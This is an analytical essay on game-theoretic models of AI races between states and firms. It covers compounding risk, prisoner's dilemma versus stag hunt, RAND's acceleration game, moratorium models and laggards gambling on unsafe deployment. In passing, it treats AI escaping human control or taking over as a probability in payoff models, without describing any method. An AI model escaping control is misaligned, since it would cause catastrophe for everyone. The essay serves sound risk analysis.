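# The slippery slope in AI competition between states: how rivals take on risk by small steps

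## How a race can raise risk by small steps

Two states competing over advanced artificial intelligence can end up in serious danger without either having decided to accept it. One takes a small risk to keep up, the other responds with a small risk of its own, and the total grows. This is often called a slippery slope. The states in question are usually the United States and China, though Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that China is yet racing toward superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at most cognitive work.

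Suppose two rival states each have a new AI system almost ready, with some safety tests still to run. Officials in the first state suspect that the second is skipping a test, so they skip one too. A rumour of this reaches the second state, which had in fact been running every test, and its officials skip one as well. A month later, both governments are discussing whether to skip another.

A false suspicion was enough to set this off. In the interview *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), the political scientist Allan Dafoe argues that if a state thinks its rival believes in a race, it has to worry about the risks the rival will take, whatever its own view of the technology. His example is Vladimir Putin's remark that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. Putin made it off the cuff at a televised event where students showed their science projects, but security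 analysts around the world seized on it.

### A cliff and a curved slope

One way to picture the danger is as a cliff, where the ground is safe up to an edge, the disaster threshold. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, compares complacency about AI to driving toward a cliff believing the car will run out of gas first. If both rivals can see the edge, a cliff is in one respect the easy case, because they know which step is fatal and can stop before it.

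In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) describes the brink of nuclear war as "a curved slope that one can stand on with some risk of slipping". The slope gets steeper toward the chasm. It is also irregular, so neither the person standing on it nor the onlookers can tell how great the risk is, or how much a few more steps would add. Schelling was writing about brinkmanship, in which a state walks down the slope on purpose to frighten an opponent tied to the same rope, but the slope is the same for two states that walk down it for other reasons.

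A single formula can hold both pictures. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two rivals who build up AI capability while safety research advances at its own steady speed. Let D be the distance by which the more capable rival has outrun safety. The hazard, meaning the chance of disaster per unit of time given that none has happened yet, is then

$$\lambda(D) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } D \le 0 \\ \lambda_0 + \phi(D) & \text{if } D > 0 \end{cases}$$

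The constant λ₀ represents the cliff, a jump in danger at the moment capability passes safety. The function φ represents the slope, a danger that starts at zero and rises as capability gets further ahead of safety. The model has only a cliff when φ is zero and only a slope when λ₀ is zero.

Fudenberg and Koh assume that φ is concave, so each further unit of distance adds no more danger than the one before and may add less, whereas Schelling's slope steepens all the way down. Nobody knows which shape fits AI. The shape matters a lot for a gradual slide because, on a steepening slope, the early steps are the least informative about the later ones. In their model, danger depends on where the leader stands and persists when the leader stops moving, so a rival who pauses above the safety line stays exposed until safety research catches up. The model's players are profit-seeking firms, but Fudenberg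 and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

### How small risks add up

Take twenty steps, each with a 2 percent chance of disaster. The chance of surviving one step is 0.98, and the chance of surviving all twenty is 0.98 multiplied by itself twenty times, so the chance of disaster somewhere along the way is

$$1 - 0.98^{20} \approx 0.33$$

or about 33 percent. After five steps it is still under 10 percent, and after thirty-five it has passed one half. When risk runs continuously instead of in steps, the chance of surviving to time t is exp(−∫λ), the exponential of minus the hazard summed over the whole period. Schelling considers a threat that exposes both sides to a 1 percent risk of enormous disaster for each week that the opponent holds out, and adds that the opponent must be able to comply soon enough to keep the cumulative risk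 tolerable. Over a full year that weekly 1 percent would come to about 41 percent.

If each step is riskier than the last, the total risk may be similar to that of equally risky steps, but more of it comes late. Suppose the first step carries a risk of 0.2 percent, the second 0.4, and so on up to 4 percent at the twentieth. The overall risk is about 35 percent. The first five steps together account for only 3 percent, while the last five carry about 17 percent for two states that have got that far.

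This arithmetic is exact only if each 2 percent is the risk of that step *given* that all the earlier ones went well. Officials who estimate every step at the outset may be counting the same danger many times. If every outcome depends on one hidden flaw that the system either has or does not have, twenty steps at 2 percent could carry a total risk of 2 percent. If each step could fail only in its own way, and no two failures could occur together, the total would be 40 percent. For AI the total is presumably somewhere between these figures, since skipped tests would miss some of the same faults and some different ones.

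### What a state buys with a skipped test

A state skips a test because testing would lower its performance in the race. Specialists call this the safety-performance tradeoff, the choice between a safer version of a technology and one more likely to win. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models this tradeoff for competing states as k = x − s, where x is a state's underlying research capability, s is what it puts into safety on a scale from 0 to 1, and k is its performance in the race. In the model, s is also the probability that the technology works without disaster if the state wins and uses it. A state that cuts s from 0.9 to 0.8 therefore gains 0.1 in performance, but its chance of causing a disaster if it wins doubles from 10 to 20 percent.

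Some of what is called safety also improves performance, so competition rewards it. Making a missile-warning program more reliable, for example, makes it both safer and more useful. Dafoe suggests reserving the word "safety" for what does not also improve performance. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a survey of the ways AI might cause a catastrophe, likewise cautions that competition does not always reduce safety, because liability, coordination and the benefits of a reliable system can increase it.

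The risk from a skipped test also falls partly on other people. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, give two examples of risk shared between states: a new technology may escalate a crisis by accident, or it may spread beyond its makers' control. Emery-Xu and colleagues point to the influenza epidemic of 1977–78, which probably started in a research laboratory and made people ill far from it. A state that considers only its own losses will accept some risks that the two states would refuse if they decided together.

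### Two games

An example with invented numbers illustrates this. Suppose a disaster would mean a loss of 100 for each state, and one skipped test raises the chance of disaster by 2 percentage points, which gives each state an expected loss of 2. Suppose also that a state gains 3 by getting ahead of its rival and loses 3 by falling behind. If both skip the test, neither gets ahead, and the two risks add up to an expected loss of about 4 for each. Each cell of the table lists State A's result first and State B's second.

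| | State B tests | State B skips |
|---|---|---|
| **State A tests** | 0, 0 | −5, +1 |
| **State A skips** | +1, −5 | −4, −4 |

A does better by skipping whether B tests (1 rather than 0) or skips (−4 rather than −5). B faces the same choice, so both skip and end at −4, though both would have got 0 by testing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual restraint. Both skipping is the game's only equilibrium, which Schelling defines as a pair of strategies each of which is the best reply to the other. An equilibrium can be bad for everyone in it, because it requires only that no player can do better by changing strategy alone.

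If getting ahead is worth 1 instead of 3, while falling behind still means a loss of 3, the states fear falling behind more than they want to get ahead.

| | State B tests | State B skips |
|---|---|---|
| **State A tests** | 0, 0 | −5, −1 |
| **State A skips** | −1, −5 | −4, −4 |

A now prefers to test if B tests, but still prefers to skip if B skips. The game has two equilibria, one with both testing and one with both skipping, and what each state does depends on what it expects the other to do. Game theorists call this a coordination game, or stag hunt. In such a game, reassuring each state that its rival will test may be enough to get both to test. Reassurance would not help in a prisoner's dilemma, where a state would skip even if it knew its rival was testing. Katzke and Futerman, in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), argue that states facing superintelligence are in a coordination game,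 a game of trust where restraint is both preferable and achievable. Which game states are in depends on facts that Katja Grace, an AI researcher, listed in Time in 2023, including how much safety a slower pace adds, how far one side's precautions protect everybody, and whether second place means a small loss or a disaster.

A slide might outlast its original reasons. This can happen if the gain from getting ahead stays at 1 and the loss from falling behind stays at 3, as before, while the risk in each skipped test rises as the states go down the slope. While the risk is below 1 percent, each state does better to skip whatever its rival does. Between 1 and 3 percent, neither state would be the first to skip, but if both are already skipping, neither will be the first to stop. Above 3 percent, a state does better to test even if its rival does not. Two states that began skipping when the risk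 was half a percent could therefore carry on until it reached 3 percent, even though they could have sustained mutual testing once it passed 1 percent.

Fudenberg and Koh find three regions in the same order in their much richer model. When the hazard is low, only racing is an equilibrium. When it is intermediate, both racing and restraint are equilibria. When it is high, only restraint is. The states in the invented example look no further than the next test, but Fudenberg and Koh also show that rivals who look ahead may hold back now because each expects the other to race later if it races now.

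### Why a close race pushes harder

A state is more tempted to skip a test the more doing so would improve its chance of winning. Dafoe describes competitive pressure as the slope of a curve that plots a state's chance of winning against its effort to win, with the rival's effort held fixed. The curve is flat in a lottery, where effort has no effect on the outcome. It is also flat for a state so far ahead or behind that a little more effort makes no difference. It can be steep when two rivals are closely matched.

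Emery-Xu and colleagues use a formula that gives Dafoe's curve an exact shape:

$$P(i \text{ wins}) = \frac{e^{mk_i}}{e^{mk_i} + e^{mk_j}}$$

The number m is the decisiveness of the race. At m = 0, performance has no effect on who wins, and as m grows, the better performer becomes more likely to win. If P is a state's chance of winning, the slope of the curve relating P to the state's lead is m·P·(1 − P), which is greatest when P is one half. With m = 2, a state level with its rival that gives up 0.1 of safety raises its chance of winning from 50 to 55 percent. For a state 1.5 points behind, the same sacrifice raises it from 4.7 to 5.7 percent. The slope doesn't measure how much a state values winning, so the trailing state may still make the sacrifice if it regards defeat as ruin.

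Schelling's slope is the danger added per step, while Dafoe's is the advantage gained per step. A state keeps taking steps as long as the advantage, weighted by how much the state values victory, exceeds its own share of the danger.

Dafoe adds that the pressure would exist even if each competitor's risks fell only on itself, because people can rationally accept more danger to themselves to keep up in a fiercer contest. Whatever raises one side's chance of winning lowers the other's, and that alone is enough to make both invest too much in winning. Shared risk makes this overinvestment worse. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Dafoe said more generally that technology only opens a door, and military and economic competition forces people through it.

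### What has to link the steps

"Slippery slope" is a descriptive phrase with no single agreed model behind it. Athenarium's *Brinkmanship and the manipulation of shared risk* quotes the game theorists Avinash Dixit and Barry Nalebuff using it for brinkmanship, where a player deliberately raises the risk to make the other give way. In a gradual slide, the risk can rise without anyone wanting it to.

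"Slippery slope" is also the name of a fallacy, which is to argue that a harmless first step will end in disaster without showing why the second step should follow from the first. Anyone who predicts a gradual slide therefore needs to show that each step makes the next more likely. Twenty risky steps in a row are not enough to show this, because they may simply have happened one after another.

Schelling worked out one such link for nuclear warning systems. A more sensitive system makes a state less likely to be caught by surprise, but more likely to attack on a false alarm. Each state's false alarms endanger the other, which tends to give the other a reason to make its own system more sensitive. If each side simply adjusts to what it sees, the increases either level off or grow without limit, depending on the size of the responses. Suppose every response is half as large as the move that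 provoked it. An initial increase of 1 then leads to a total of 1 + ½ + ¼ + ..., which never exceeds 2. With responses nine-tenths as large, the total approaches 10, and with responses as large as the provocation, there is no limit. So rivals can respond to each other's every move and still end up close to where they began. Schelling still calls this end point a prisoner's dilemma, because the reciprocal increases have only made attack more likely on both sides. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found something of this link in the laboratory, where players' unsafe choices depended more on what opponents had done and who was behind than on the players' taste for risk.

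The second way risk can grow does not depend on a rival's response. It happens when a series of risky steps causes no harm, by luck, and people come to see such steps as safe. Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, take this idea from studies of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986. Engineers had seen erosion in the shuttle's O-ring seals on earlier flights. Managers treated each safe return as further evidence that the shuttle was safe to fly, until those who urged caution had to prove that a launch was unsafe. Boeing similarly widened the authority of the flight-control software on its 737 MAX in stages, and each change was assessed as acceptable. Both examples involve organisations, so applying the lesson to governments assumes that officials learn from uneventful steps in the same way. Barkett and colleagues also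 chose cases that ended in disaster, and they grant that such cases show how the drift works but not how often it ends badly.

An uneventful step is evidence of safety, though very weak evidence, so they go a little too far in calling it a logical error to treat the absence of disaster as evidence of safety. An official might begin at even odds between two hypotheses, that each step is perfectly safe and that each carries a 2 percent risk of disaster. A quiet step is certain under the first hypothesis and 98 percent likely under the second, so five in a row should raise the official's confidence in the first only to about 52.5 percent. An official who becomes confident of safety after those five steps has greatly overestimated the strength of the evidence.

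## One-shot models: the race to the bottom on safety

In most formal models of an AI race, each side decides once how careful to be, without seeing the other's decision, and the modeller works out which pairs of choices are in equilibrium. Because there are no steps, such a model cannot show a slide happening, but it can show where one would stop and why two rivals might stay there even if both would prefer more safety. In a race to the bottom, competition drives every rival to less safety than all of them would prefer together.

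### The winner's safety level

Much of the later work builds on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a short paper that a journal republished in 2016. It models several teams competing to build the first true AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. As in the later model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, a team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and s is also the chance that its AI works without disaster if it wins. Here the team with the highest score always builds the AI, so only that team's safety level affects the chance of disaster.

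A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

The simplest case, and the safest of the three they studied, is the one where no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. A team that trims its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth s × e to it, so the expected gain is εse/µ. But with n teams it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case its AI is now ε more likely to fail. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the loss, at s = µ/(en). The chance of disaster is then

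$$1 - \frac{\mu}{en}$$

as long as µ is smaller than en. Otherwise every team takes full precautions and the risk is zero.

With µ = 1 and an enmity (e) of 1, two teams run a 50 percent risk of disaster and five teams run an 80 percent risk. If µ stays at 1, lowering enmity to 0.75 reduces the risk for two teams to 33 percent, and at 0.5 they take every precaution. A larger µ also reduces the risk, because cutting corners then rarely changes who wins.

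Extra teams weaken the deterrent here, because a team with many rivals will probably lose, and its carelessness will then have harmed nobody. They do not strengthen the temptation, since the gain in the chance of winning is ε/µ however many teams there are. If each team knows its own capability but not the others', extra teams can lower the risk, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team seldom wins in a large field. The effect depends on µ. With an enmity of 0.5 and µ = 3, the risk is higher with five teams (17 percent) than with two (8 percent), but with µ = 6 it is about 0.5 percent with five teams and 2 percent with two.

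Although the teams in the model choose only once, Armstrong and colleagues suggest that real teams might reach the equilibrium gradually, cutting safety a little at a time in response to each other. They call this a ratchet effect. The steps can be calculated from their assumptions. If two teams with µ = 1 and e = 1 start at full safety and take turns choosing the best reply to the other's current level, the first drops to 0.82 and the second to 0.70. The first then drops to 0.62 and the second to 0.57. Each team undercuts the other by less each time, and both approach a safety level of 0.50, which means an even chance of disaster.

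The players in the model are "teams", but a team could be a state, and Armstrong and colleagues mention trust between nations as one way to lower enmity. In a race between two states, the number of teams, n, is fixed at 2, but enmity can still vary, as can how much recklessness helps a team win.

### The RAND game

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) replace the teams with two countries and reduce the choice to two options. A country can develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most cognitive work, at a baseline pace, or it can accelerate and give up some precautions.

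Exactly one country gets to AGI first. It receives A and the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country wins with probability x, less than one half. If either accelerates, both lose c, the expected damage from haste.

Suppose A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.3. Two countries at the baseline pace each expect a payoff of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6. If one country accelerates alone, it expects 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 − c = 7.6 − c, and its slower rival expects 4.4 − c.

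| | Country 2: baseline | Country 2: accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1: baseline** | 6, 6 | 4.4 − c, 7.6 − c |
| **Country 1: accelerates** | 7.6 − c, 4.4 − c | 6 − c, 6 − c |

Against a rival at the baseline pace, a country that accelerates gets 7.6 − c instead of 6, so accelerating pays if c is below 1.6. Against a rival that accelerates, it gets 6 − c instead of 4.4 − c, so accelerating pays whatever c is. In general, accelerating is the better choice against either kind of rival when

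$$(0.5 - x)(A - B) > c$$

The left side is the value of a head start, which is the extra chance of being first multiplied by how much better first place is than second. When this value exceeds c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. For example, at c = 1 both accelerate and each gets 5, though each would have got 6 if neither had accelerated. When c is larger than this value, they are in a coordination game.

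Whether 1.6 is a lot depends on how bad a disaster would be. If each country would lose 100 in a disaster, c reaches 1.6 when haste raises the chance of disaster by 1.6 percentage points. If each would lose 20, haste has to raise it by 8 points.

Even in a coordination game, restraint is wise only if the rival is likely enough to hold back too. A country that thinks its rival will hold back with probability r gains 1.6 − rc on average by accelerating, so it should hold back only if r is more than 1.6/c. That threshold is 80 percent at c = 2 and 20 percent at c = 8.

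In RAND's game, the first country to accelerate causes all the danger and the second adds none. The cost c therefore doesn't affect a country's choice once its rival is accelerating. No disaster is bad enough to make a country slow down alone, so a race that has started never stops by itself. Abraham and colleagues list this assumption about danger among those that future work might change. If the second country's acceleration added danger with an expected cost above 1.6, a country would do better to hold back even while its rival accelerated. The slide would then stop by itself, as it did at 3 percent in the example of the skipped tests.

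### Choosing again until AGI arrives

AGI is unlikely to hang on a single decision, so Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose repeatedly. In each round AGI fails to appear with probability p, and the countries collect returns on their progress so far. These are C each if both kept to the baseline pace and D each if both accelerated. A country that accelerated alone gets F. If each country picks one pace and sticks to it, mutual restraint is an equilibrium when

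$$\frac{1-p}{p}\,\big[(0.5 - x)(A - B) - c\big] < C - F$$

If c = 1, a single round is a prisoner's dilemma and the square bracket equals 0.6. If p is 0.9, so that AGI takes ten rounds on average, restraint holds as long as C exceeds F by more than about 0.07. If p is 0.5, the difference has to exceed 0.6. Early returns can therefore make restraint hold, especially while AGI is far off, provided the careful pace yields higher returns in the meantime.

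That proviso is doubtful, because a country that accelerates alone would presumably have better products and weapons before AGI arrives, which would make F larger than C. These early gains weaken the incentive for restraint. If F exceeds C by 0.1 and p is 0.9, c has to exceed 2.5 instead of 1.6.

Countries that can respond to each other have better prospects. Under a strategy that game theorists call a grim trigger, both hold back until one accelerates, and after that both accelerate for good. Rearranged, RAND's condition for this to sustain restraint is

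$$c + \frac{p}{1-p}(C - D) > (1-p)(0.5 - x)(A - B) + p(F - D)$$

The left side is what a country that cheats loses once the race becomes permanent, and the right side is what it gains from one round's head start. If early returns are the same at every pace, the condition simplifies to c > 1.6(1 − p). At p = 0.9, c only has to exceed 0.16, so countries that would race in a single round could hold back over many rounds. At p = 0.3, c has to exceed 1.12.

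Retaliation deters less as AGI gets closer, because a country that cheats is more likely to win before the other can respond. RAND keeps p the same in every round, so its model leaves out the case where officials see AGI approaching and expect p to fall. The threat of retaliation also depends on each country noticing that the other has accelerated, so Abraham and colleagues put much weight on verification.

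### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt?

People who think a race is unavoidable tend to describe a prisoner's dilemma. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose 2024 forecast of the next decade in AI reportedly had readers in US policy circles, argued that arms control would be extremely unstable because each side would be too tempted to break out of an agreement and too afraid that the other would. Hunter Ash, a commentator, argued in 2026 that the comparison with nuclear weapons fails. A country can build nuclear weapons without using them, but people who fear superintelligence think that building it amounts to using it. The loser would have nothing to retaliate with, so Ash thinks deterrence could work only if the chance of doom were well above 50 percent.

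*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post of August 2026 on the forum LessWrong, answers Ash with a game in which each side either builds superintelligence or does not. If neither builds, both get 0. A side that builds alone wins a gain of G if it keeps control of its AI. With probability q it loses control, and everyone suffers a loss of L. Building alone is better than mutual restraint only if (1 − q)G is greater than qL. The game therefore turns from a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt when q passes

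$$q^* = \frac{G}{G + L}$$

If doom is as bad as victory is good, q* is 50 percent, roughly Ash's figure. q* falls to 10 percent if doom is nine times as bad, and to 1 percent if doom is ninety-nine times as bad.

This formula leaves out how bad it would be to lose to the rival, although in RAND's game a worse second place makes racing more attractive. The two games define restraint differently. In RAND's game, restrained countries still develop AGI, only more slowly, and one of them comes second. In the post's game, restrained countries build nothing, so a country that trusts its rival has no reason to fear losing.

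Because a rival might build in secret, as Ash worries, whether a side should hold back depends on how much it trusts the other. If losing is as bad as winning is good, as the post assumes, a side should hold back only when its confidence in the rival's restraint exceeds (1 − q)G/(qL). If doom is nine times as bad as victory is good (L = 9G), that threshold is about 90 percent when q is 11 percent, and 44 percent when q is 20 percent. Just past the crossover at q = 10 percent, then, the game is a stag hunt in which almost any suspicion is enough to make a side race. The post correctly identifies the game as a stag hunt and concedes that verification and assurance are the hard part.

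The ratio of L to G also depends on personal preferences. One reader commented under the post that, for an individual leader, getting superintelligence soon could mean living more or less forever instead of dying of old age.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) also derive a stag hunt in *Against racing to AGI*, but they start from the payoffs that an advocate of racing might assume and revise them in three stages. Each number below is one state's payoff.

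| | Neither races | It races alone | Both race | It holds back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The advocate's view | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| With the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| With doubts about the prize | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| With the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The dangers of an AI race include AI escaping control, a preventive war by the side that expects to lose, and weaker nuclear deterrence. The winner also might not be able to dominate everyone else. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that AI companies cannot currently stop a determined state from stealing their models, and that a state facing defeat could sabotage the leader's data centres. Cooperation makes mutual restraint more valuable because rivals could share safety research and reduce the risk of military escalation.

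The numbers are meant only to rank the outcomes. After the first revision, each state should still race, since 4 is still better than 3 and 1 is better than 0. The second revision produces a tie, and the third breaks it in favour of restraint. The third assumes that cooperation between the rivals would work well, which is a large part of what advocates of racing deny. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum could have gone further with the first revision. They count the extra danger only when both states race. If a state racing alone is dangerous too, as in RAND's game, the 4 should also be lower.

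Even in the last row, a state does better by racing if its rival races. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race, because they do not think any rival is certain to race. A state that races makes its rival more likely to race, so racing may become a self-fulfilling prophecy.

### Pausing against a rival that races

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, argue that a moratorium on superintelligence could be in a state's own interest, in some cases even if its rival keeps developing it. In their model, two states choose between pausing, which is completely safe, and racing, where the winner's AI has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, a figure taken from surveys of AI researchers.

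The outcome depends mainly on how costly a catastrophe would be compared with the value of a safe win. For two equally capable states, in a contest that is fairly decisive and leaves the loser with nothing, their formulas give two thresholds:

- Below a cost of about 1.6 times the value of a safe win (close to the RAND example only by coincidence), both states race.
- Between 1.6 and about 8.9, the game is a stag hunt, which they call Trust.
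- Above 8.9, each state pauses whatever the other does.

Pausing against a racing rival can make sense here because, as in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, only the winner's precautions affect the risk of catastrophe. If a state pauses while an equal rival races, its chance of winning falls from 50 percent to 18, but any win would be safe, so the overall risk falls from 15 percent to about 12. Pausing is worthwhile only if the catastrophe would be very bad.

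This is a strange moratorium, since one of the states ends up with superintelligence even if both pause. "Pausing" in the model means slower development with no risk, which no real pause could guarantee. A safe victory would also be worth less if the losing state could go on to build its own dangerous AI, a possibility that Roussel and colleagues leave for later work.

Roussel and colleagues' thresholds are sensitive to how closely capability decides the winner. Doubling the amount of chance in the contest lowers the two thresholds from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 2.2. They describe this chance element as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. But somebody always wins in their formulas, so it measures how much a lead in capability improves the chance of winning.

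### When the two states judge the risk differently

In RAND's game, the post's game and the moratorium model, both states have the same view of the danger. Real governments may disagree about it, and in a coordination game the less worried government's choice determines what both do.

In the RAND example, suppose one country puts the harm from haste at 3 and the other at 1. The second accelerates whatever its rival does, because 1 is below 1.6. The first would have preferred restraint, but its best reply to an accelerating rival is to accelerate too. The same happens in the LessWrong game if doom is nine times as bad as victory is good and the states put the probability of doom at 20 and 5 percent. An agreement needs both states to be past the crossover, so the average of their estimates doesn't show whether one is possible.

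In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025) proves a similar result. Each player, which could be a state or a firm, decides how loosely to restrain a new technology, and looser restraint makes it stronger. Disaster strikes them all if the most reckless player crosses a threshold whose position nobody knows. In equilibrium, all players choose the same level of restraint, which depends only on the preferences of the player keenest to win. The players agree on the odds of disaster but differ in how much they value winning. A player who was too optimistic about the odds would presumably lead the others to loosen restraint in the same way.

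In the moratorium model, a state that fears catastrophe enough will pause even if its rival races. If one state puts the harm from a catastrophe at 12 and its equally capable rival puts it at 1, the first pauses and the second races. The pause helps only a little, because the racing state probably wins and the risk of catastrophe is still about 12 percent.

Two states can also fail to agree on restraint even when they judge the risk identically. If both put the harm from haste at 2 in the RAND example, they could sustain restraint. But if one thinks there is more than a 20 percent chance that the other's estimate is below 1.6, it should accelerate. Abraham and colleagues conclude that a shared assessment of the risk has to be common knowledge, so that each country knows the other holds it.

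States may misjudge defeat as well as disaster. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes states as systematically undervaluing the option to wait because they see coming second as a threat to survival. In the RAND example, lowering B from 2 to −10, which is outside the range that Abraham and colleagues consider, raises the point at which the game becomes a coordination game from 1.6 to 4.

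There is little evidence about the two governments' estimates. The LessWrong post relies mostly on the heads of AI companies, two of whom, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk, have put the chance of an AI takeover at 10 percent or more. It also notes that Xi Jinping mentioned loss-of-control risks in a speech, but that this is hard to interpret. Roussel and colleagues infer from opinion polls, open letters by researchers, and the declaration that 28 countries signed at the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park that the perceived cost of catastrophe is rising. Voters and researchers do not set either state's policy, though, and the White House called its AI plan of July 2025 *Winning the Race*. The models therefore show that restraint would suit a state that is worried enough and trusts its rival enough, but it is still unclear whether the United States and China are two such states.

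### Firms, and the number of competitors

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When an industry's fixed resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster when it does. Beyond a critical number of firms, they all race even though each expects to lose more from AGI than it gains.

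Dziuda explained why in an account by UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's policy school: a firm that stays out suffers the catastrophe anyway, so it may as well take part and hope to win. The countries in RAND's model are in the same position when c drops out of their comparison. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI forward. With few firms in the race, it can also lower the risk of disaster, because they spend part of them on safety. Once the number of firms passes the critical number, more resources raise the risk.

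Only some of this applies to states, since no regulator can merge the United States with China. But each country has several AI firms, and a government that cannot restrain the rivalry among them may find it harder to slow down than RAND's game implies, because Abraham and colleagues assume that countries direct their companies.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to separate two causes of haste among AI labs: the contest for the prize, and the fact that each lab counts only its own share of the danger. In the main example, three competing labs go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A rule shared by all three labs would lengthen this to 69 months and cut the chance to about 4 percent. The 18 months and the 75 percent are assumptions taken from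 a scenario, so the more useful result is how much of the gap each cause explains. The contest accounts for about 65 percent of it on average, or 44 percent if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent. That fits Dafoe's point that rivals would invest too much in winning even if each bore all of its own risk.

Gan also finds that one lab's restraint achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals only partly match its slowdown. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful, expecting that if a firm can credibly commit to caution, its competitors will slow down in response. Neither finding is about governments, whose commitments may be easier or harder to believe than those of firms.

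The models differ on whether more competitors make a race more dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues mostly find that they do, as do Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that firms may also wait to learn from their rivals' experiments. Polborn's earlier solo paper finds that a contest between two players is the worst case if they value winning much less than they fear disaster.

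In Polborn's contest, a slightly stronger technology is less likely to change the winner when there are many competitors, whereas in the model of Armstrong and colleagues the gain from recklessness stays the same as the field grows. Polborn also assumes that a reckless player can destroy everyone without winning, while Armstrong and colleagues assume that a reckless team that loses does no harm. A third state entering the American and Chinese race would therefore raise the danger if only the winner's AI could cause a catastrophe, and might lower it if any competitor's could.

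## Leaders, laggards and what rivals know about each other

A government that is behind in an AI race can wait until it understands the technology better, or it can gamble on what it already has. One-shot models leave out the option to wait. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a working paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe that is still marked as preliminary, models two states that repeatedly choose between waiting and gambling.

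### A race in which states can wait

Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, and both states can see both levels. Each period runs as follows:

1. Both states choose at the same moment. Each can wait, or deploy any version of the technology that its knowledge allows. A state at level 2 can deploy its strongest version or a weaker one that it understands better. A state at level 1 has only one version, at the very limit of what it understands.
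2. A deployment wins the race, causes a disaster or fizzles. If both states deploy, the stronger version goes first, and the other state gets its try only if the first one fizzles. Two versions of equal strength go in random order.
3. If the race is still undecided, each state has a fixed chance of rising one level, and a new period begins.

The chance of disaster depends on the gap between what a state knows and what it deploys, so the strongest version is the riskiest, though it is also less likely to fizzle. A state that reaches level 3 has mastered the technology and wins at once, with no danger to anyone. This assumption is optimistic, but the results are much the same when level 3 is as risky as the other levels.

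Each state loses 1 if there is a disaster. Otherwise, the winner loses nothing and the other state loses e, the enmity between the two, which lies between 0 and 1. Both states therefore always prefer defeat to disaster.

### When the state behind gambles

Suppose a laggard is certain to lose if it waits, which costs it e. If it tries its only version once, it causes a disaster with probability δ. With probability σ the attempt fizzles, and it loses anyway. The attempt costs δ + σe on average, so it is worth making when

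$$e(1-\sigma) > \delta$$

Let δ be 20 percent and σ 50 percent, so the attempt succeeds 30 percent of the time. At an enmity of 0.6, the laggard makes the attempt because its expected loss is 0.5, compared with 0.6 if it waits. If enmity is only 0.3, it waits, since the expected loss is 0.35 from trying and 0.3 from waiting. A bitter enemy also waits if its technology is poor. For example, if the attempt fizzles 70 percent of the time and succeeds only 10 percent, a laggard with an enmity of 0.6 expects to lose 0.62 by trying, which is more than the 0.6 it would lose by waiting.

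In the full model, the laggard may also catch up, but the logic is the same. A laggard cuts corners if it is hostile enough to hate losing to its rival and close enough behind for the risk to be worthwhile. Otherwise it waits. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe suggest that Britain would be unlikely to trade safety for speed to beat the United States to a new weapon, while Russia might.

A laggard that catches up has less reason to gamble, because it can now deploy a system as powerful as its old one while understanding it better. The shared risk can therefore fall as the race gets closer. This is compatible with Dafoe's point that pressure peaks when rivals are level, because his curve measures what a little more effort gains, whereas a laggard here has no safe way to compete.

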